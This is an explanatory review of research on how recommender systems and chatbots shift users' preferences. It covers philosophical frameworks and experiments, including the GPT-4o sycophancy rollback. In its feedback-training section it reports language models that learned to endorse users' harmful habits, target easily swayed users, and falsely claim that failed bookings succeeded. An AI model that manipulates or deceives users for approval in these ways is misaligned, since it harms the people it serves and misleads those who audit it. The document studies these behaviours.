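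A short horizon is not safe either. Clickbait gets an immediate click but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead shows clickbait because it counts only the click. With a longer horizon, it shows proper news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later recommendations to harm. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system with a long horizon might also learn to addict its users, which takes longer than a short horizon allows.

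Sometimes an AI has an incentive to influence the user only at intermediate horizons. In one example, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over ten, influence totals 24 and inaction 10. Over sixteen, influence totals 15 and inaction 16. A designer who tested this system only at five and sixteen steps would find no incentive to influence the user, although there is one at every horizon from six to fifteen.

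It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will go on watching afterwards. It seems myopic because it makes one choice at a time, but if its designers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy a long-horizon planner would find.

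### Why perfect inference would not settle the matter

The DR-MDP examples assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and exactly how each action changes the person's current one. This is far more than any method of value inference can provide, yet even with this knowledge the designer would still have to choose which reward function to serve.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people who would protect natural Bob from influenced Bob would side with the energised Diana against the tired one. A general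 rule that uses only the reward functions and how they change must treat Bob and Diana alike.

Adding the cognitive state to an ordinary MDP's state doesn't remove the problem. The reward function must still assign a value to exposing Bob while he is influenced, and the designer must decide whether that value comes from Bob's preferences at that moment or in another cognitive state. A designer who always uses Bob's preferences at that moment has chosen real-time reward without discussing it. Any rule the designer chooses can be implemented as an ordinary MDP with a single, fixed reward function, if necessary by including the whole history in the state, but the designer would have based that reward function on a moral judgement rather than inferring it from the data.

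One objection is that the two stories differ, since conspiracy theories mislead Bob but exercise doesn't mislead Diana, and that a fuller description would distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete but doubt that designers could elicit everything morally relevant from people as rewards. The objection does show that designers should look for an answer in how the change came about, but after adding those facts to the description, they must still decide which ones make a change legitimate.

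### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers have long discussed similar conflicts within a life. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) distinguishes two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, a future person either is you or is someone else, and which of these is true is a further fact beyond any continuity of body and mind. On the Complex View, being the same person consists only in these continuities, which come in degrees. Parfit compares this with a nation's history. Once we know how much of England's people and political system survived the Norman Conquest, there is no further question of whether the nation survived.

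Parfit considers the psychological links the most important. A person is strongly "connected" to her past if she remembers it, carries out intentions she formed then, and still has the same character. If few of these links remain, it can be natural to speak of an earlier self. He argues that, on the Complex View, weak connections make it more plausible that a convict deserves less punishment for an old crime, or that an old promise no longer binds the person who made it. He stresses that the view supports such claims but does not entail them.

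One of his examples is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks for her consent as only his later self. In middle age he asks her to consent. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her cynical husband cannot release her on his behalf.

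Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, whatever he says later. The friend can justify refusing him without appealing to successive selves, because addiction impairs his judgement. The woman who asks for fast food could be in either position. If she is giving in to a craving, her assistant has the friend's reason to refuse. If she has thought it over and now cares less about her health, the assistant has only a reason like the wife's.

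We can test the wife's reasoning on Bob. If natural Bob makes the system promise never to show him conspiracy theories, influenced Bob can't release it from that promise, which seems a good result. But the same reasoning protects whichever self asks first, so a convinced conspiracy theorist could ask for the opposite promise before his doubts begin and be unable to release the system from it later.

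Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how people should make decisions for themselves when their values have changed or may change. In one example, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation would suit her as she is now. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. In another, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would regret that the novel falls short of them. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret not having met them. Deciding by the values she will end up with doesn't help, because she will regret either choice.

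Pettigrew argues that a person should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. We can apply this to Bob by rating each possible future according to the selves it contains. If the system does nothing, every self is natural and rates each step at 10. If it exposes him, his present self rates each step at −100 and his later self rates it at 100. The average is higher than 10 if the later self has more than 55% of the weight. Once the two selves' ratings are on a common scale, the choice depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to setting them.

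One could follow Parfit and give less weight to selves who are less connected to the present one. This would help to distinguish Diana from Bob, since Diana has nearly the same memories and character after a run as before, while Bob may have lost much of his. But it would also discount a man who had left a cult and changed just as much for the better. Carroll and colleagues also object that a person who resets the weights at each decision may make plans that she later abandons.

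Pettigrew has also written about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew discusses the objection that a nudge may pass only because it changed people's values. Influenced Bob, for example, would approve of his conversion. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's stronger test requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this to policies with many steps. Bob's conversion fails the stronger test, but so does nudging Diana, since she objects beforehand.

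### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, because doing nothing always satisfies it. Since any system that people use a lot will influence them, Kanwal and Tran propose to govern this influence instead of avoiding it. They treat preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and they cite decades of psychology to argue that people partly construct their preferences by acting on them. Their model tracks the person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how designers present it, which makes it possible to trace an effect to one or the other.

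The system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, which it can only estimate, within limits set by five criteria. Applied to Bob, they give different answers:

| Criterion | What it requires | Would it stop the system converting Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of his preferences stays below a limit | Only if he remains torn |
| Reflective endorsement | His dissatisfaction, looking back from the end, stays below a limit | No, because he approves by then |
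| Bounded influence | His preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline | Yes, if the limit is strict |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind his preferences don't grow, on average | Yes, if the theories are false and the system can tell |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what he wants, the more it keeps his options open | Only if it is unsure |

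Epistemic integrity comes closest to explaining why the two stories differ, because converting Bob gives him false beliefs and nudging Diana need not. The criterion addresses the complaint that the reward numbers leave out how a change came about. However, Kanwal and Tran limit the criterion to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it would not rule out a system that used only true stories to make Bob care less about his family.

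Bounded influence is then the main protection, and its formula has problems. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's average preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The distance from the baseline must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum over all steps must stay within a budget. The maximum is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits only how far the person may be from the baseline, so a system could use up the whole allowance in one step. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor gives a pupil a love of chess that puts her preferences 0.1 away from the baseline for good, the sum reaches 1 after ten steps and 10 after a hundred, although nothing further has happened to her. Because the formula compares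 average preferences, a system that tossed a coin to push Bob to one of two opposite extremes could score zero. Measuring only the new change at each step, and averaging the distances instead of the preferences, would fix much of this.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to represent the layers, measure the distances, set the limits and choose the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be a suitable baseline in education, and concede that non-intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. These choices require the same moral judgements as the eight objectives did, but designers would have to make them openly and one at a time.

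### Following present wishes

A simpler response is to build AI that serves what people want now rather than what they wanted when its developers trained it. This is sometimes called dynamic alignment, as opposed to static alignment. Suppose people ask for AI that promotes welfare, and later come to think that this should include the welfare of animals. A dynamically aligned system would adopt the broader idea of welfare, while a statically aligned one would keep the old one.

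The main argument for dynamic alignment is respect for the people who will live with these systems. Moral views have often improved, and a widely used system fixed to today's views could make it harder for later generations to revise them. Static goals seem better for a few tasks, such as warning people away from buried nuclear waste, where most attempts to change the goal would be malicious. Even there, later generations might have good reasons to change how the warning works, so it may be better to protect an adaptable system against attackers than to prevent all changes to it.

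Dynamic alignment also has drawbacks. A system that follows people's current wishes has to keep finding out what they are, which may mean monitoring their messages, movements or speech. Current wishes also conflict, as when a smoker wants to quit but also wants a cigarette, and a system that always follows the strongest wish doesn't help someone trying to keep a New Year's resolution.

Both kinds of system may also have a reason to influence people. A static system does best if people still want what they wanted during training, so it might keep new ideas from them. A dynamic system does best if they come to want things that are easy to provide. The dynamic system arguably leaves people freer because it lets their values change, but not much freer if it chooses how they change.

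What a dynamic system does to Bob depends on how it plans. If it plans three steps ahead to maximise real-time reward, which judges each moment by his wishes at that moment, it converts him. A safer design, like one of Everitt and colleagues' agents, plans each step as if his present wishes will last for ever. It leaves natural Bob alone, however far ahead it plans. But if a friend converts Bob, the system will show him conspiracy theories for as long as he wants them. To justify refusing, a designer would have to argue that the friend's influence was illegitimate, and Bob's present wishes provide no grounds for that.

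## What learning from user feedback does to users' preferences

In real cases, unlike Bob's invented one, a company has to estimate both its users' preferences and how its recommendations change them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers predict these changes before they deploy a new recommendation policy, and train the policy to avoid causing suspicious changes.

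### Predicting a change before causing it

At each step, the recommender shows a user a list of items and she picks one. Her preferences at time t are a vector u_t, and the value of an item x to her is the dot product x · u_t. The method assumes she picks by the Boltzmann rule. A neural network takes the lists she has seen and the choices she has made, and estimates her next preferences. Since preferences can't be observed directly, training adjusts the estimates to make her recorded choices as probable as possible.

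To forecast a new policy's effect, the designers start from a user's real history. The network estimates her preferences, the new policy produces a list, and the program draws a simulated choice from that list. The program adds this choice to her history as if it had happened and repeats the process. Many such runs give a forecast of her preferences under the new policy before anyone has used it. The network has to work on histories unlike those it was trained on, so the training data should come from varied past policies.

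The researchers don't try to define a good change. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and flag anything far from them. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is how her preferences would develop if the recommender showed her random items, which stands in for a user who could see everything and choose freely. The distance from a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

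where x_t is the item she picks under the new policy. If she has come to value angry political videos at 5, and would have valued them at 1 after random recommendations, each one she watches adds 4.

The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the items users pick, based on their present preferences, their initial ones and their natural ones. It therefore mixes three of the eight objectives: real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. On simulated users, the scores were:

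| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users towards a single set of preferences that made their choices more predictable and so increased engagement. The researchers had built such a set into the simulation, so the result shows that a recommender will manipulate people when it has the opportunity, but not how often that opportunity arises. The penalised recommender was also bound to do well on the total, because it was trained to maximise that total. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss many companies would be reluctant to accept.

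These figures come from training on the simulated users themselves, but a company would have to train on the network's forecasts. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender still scored much higher, with a true total of 15.5 against 3.4. But the network's forecasts put the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on them would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated how much the unpenalised one changed people.

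### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained real language models, although the users were still simulated. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, then repeated the cycle.

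Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to approve of a habit they knew was harmful, and rewarded it when it did. The trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever. In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

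Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers mixed "gameable" users, who would reward this, with users who preferred honest advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, and the gameable users' profiles listed traits such as being easily convinced by the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to treat everyone else properly.

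An example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while the others rate them 3 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, honesty towards everyone earns an average rating of 7.92, encouragement for everyone earns 3.12, and encouragement for only the gameable users earns 8.02. Targeting them therefore earns the highest average rating however rare they are, as long as the model can recognise them. The targeting is also hard to notice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no gameable user among them.

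The model could recognise gameable users from arbitrary clues. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target people who liked red. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the model could distinguish the two groups only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users, so its mistakes also affected people who had never rewarded such behaviour.

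Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data reduced the harm only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better for the therapist. In the booking task, however, the model switched from lying to discouraging people from booking at all. It told someone who wanted tickets for a film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because manipulation is still rewarded after each form of it is removed.

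These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate, but weaker evidence that it changes what people want. The pharmacist already wanted permission, and the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes of values. One of their settings comes closer to tampering. Users who were undecided about trying something risky, such as gambling, became much more likely to do it because the model learned to leave out the dangers. But the researchers assumed in their simulation that people who took the risk would enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, an assumption they admit is unrealistic.

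Feedback from real users has similar weaknesses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose developers trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. The paper reports that users often give one at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "have a good night" are common, and rarely when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. The predictions therefore favoured flattery and long answers. After one experiment failed, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

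### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

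The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the model. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

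In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help with advice that people like today and regret next week. But, as with Bob, a longer horizon can also strengthen the incentive to change what satisfies people. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the update changed anyone's preferences. To find out, researchers have to question the same people before and after they use a chatbot.

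### Measuring people before and after

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as their close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than for the neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale. These participants also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people.

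These effects are small, but random assignment makes it likely that the sycophancy caused them. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices would make it more sycophantic, and three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot made people a little less satisfied with each other.

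Even a single conversation with a sycophantic AI can affect people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right than those who had talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends and about half a point more willing to use the AI again.

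An AI may change users' preferences without flattering them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Both the humans and the AI were instructed to be supportive and empathetic. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

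These people's values may not have changed. Someone who expects a chatbot to be cold, and finds that it listens well, has learned something about chatbots. Like Giles and Chan's music listener, she may have the same values as before. This would also explain why only personal conversations had an effect, since small talk reveals little about how well an AI comforts people. The drop in satisfaction with friends in the sycophancy trial is harder to explain this way, because the chatbot taught people nothing new about their friends. It may have raised the standard by which people judged their friends.

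An AI also doesn't need to know much about someone to gain influence over them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more useful and took more of its advice as the sessions went on. The researchers personalised some of the chatbots with either a memory of earlier sessions or the participant's survey answers. Perceived usefulness grew no faster with the personalised chatbots, and participants were at first less willing to take their advice, though the survey group caught up over time.

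In the trials by Ibrahim and Shi, the researchers chose how the chatbots behaved. Neither team trained a chatbot on its participants' feedback and then measured how it affected them. The experiments with simulated users did both, but included no real people. The evidence that feedback shapes a chatbot's behaviour and the evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects its users are therefore each stronger than the evidence for the whole process.

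### The effort of steering an algorithm

Users can also try to influence the system. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out mathematically how much foresight they need to do so. One example is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a certain singer, whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side decides whether to start listening to what the platform offers, but her impulsive side decides how long she continues. The platform's objective is to keep her listening for as long as possible.

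Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and holds her for three songs, while the singer is worth 8 and holds her for six. If most other users prefer the singer, the platform will offer the singer first. She can refuse and get nothing this time, after which the platform will conclude that she is a calm-music listener and offer calm music from then on. With a discount factor of γ, refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ) and always accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ), so she should refuse only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must satisfy

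$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}} = \frac{10}{10-8} = 5$$

If she plans fewer than five rounds ahead, she accepts the singer every time, and the platform never learns that she would have preferred something else. She therefore loses 2 a round for as long as she uses the platform.

A button that signals disinterest would make this easier, even if pressing it were a small nuisance that lowered her utility by 1. She could then tell the platform what she wants and still accept the singer about half the time in that first round, so she would get 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. The horizon she needs would fall from 5 rounds to 3.5.

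The user has to look furthest ahead when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when giving in does the least harm. She would have to look ten rounds ahead if the singer were worth 9, but she would lose only 1 a round by not doing so. The model also assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her, that the platform knows how each type of user behaves, and that her interests stay the same throughout a session. It takes her deliberate side's view as her true interest, a normative assumption like siding with the energised Diana. Shirali did not test the model on people.

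### Assistants that hold a population to its past

An assistant that learns its user's values accurately could still hold her back if it learns them slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population of 1,000 people who each have a personal AI. A list of numbers V represents a person's values, M is the AI's model of them, and E is the set of values that would serve the person best in present social conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, each step changes V and M as follows:

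$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad M \leftarrow M + \lambda(V - M)$$

The person moves towards E at a rate w as she learns from experience, while the AI pulls her towards its record of her past values with strength α. The AI updates this record at a rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the AI influences her, whether or not it serves her well.

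If E drifts steadily, her values end up following it at a fixed distance, equal to (α + λ)/(λw) steps of drift. With their default learning rate of w = 0.05, this gives:

| Pull of the AI (α) | Speed at which the AI updates (λ) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Stronger influence always increases the lag, and faster updating reduces it. Influence increases the lag because the model assumes that the AI pulls people towards their past preferences. An AI that introduced its user to new ideas would need a different equation. The simulations show how large the effect could be if assistants pull people towards past preferences, but not that assistants do this.

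Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in norms. The population recovered quickly at α = 0.1 but seemed trapped at α = 0.5, where people kept using their assistants because the two still agreed with each other. But in the equations above, the gap left by a single shock always closes eventually if E then stays constant. With the default settings, half of it closes in about 25 steps at α = 0.1 and about 80 at α = 0.5, and the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. If norms depend partly on what people already value, the delay also slows the change in the norms themselves, which the researchers call "double stagnation".

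Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment as a remedy. The AI reduces its pull when the person's values are far from E, the values that would serve her best, and restores it once she has caught up. In the simulation, this worked best when the AI also updated its record faster during the change. But a real assistant would have to know E to do this. If it took prevailing norms as its guide, it would treat a woman who rejected an unjust norm as someone who had failed to adapt. The researchers accept that such resistance can be a moral necessity, but in their model it is only a loss.
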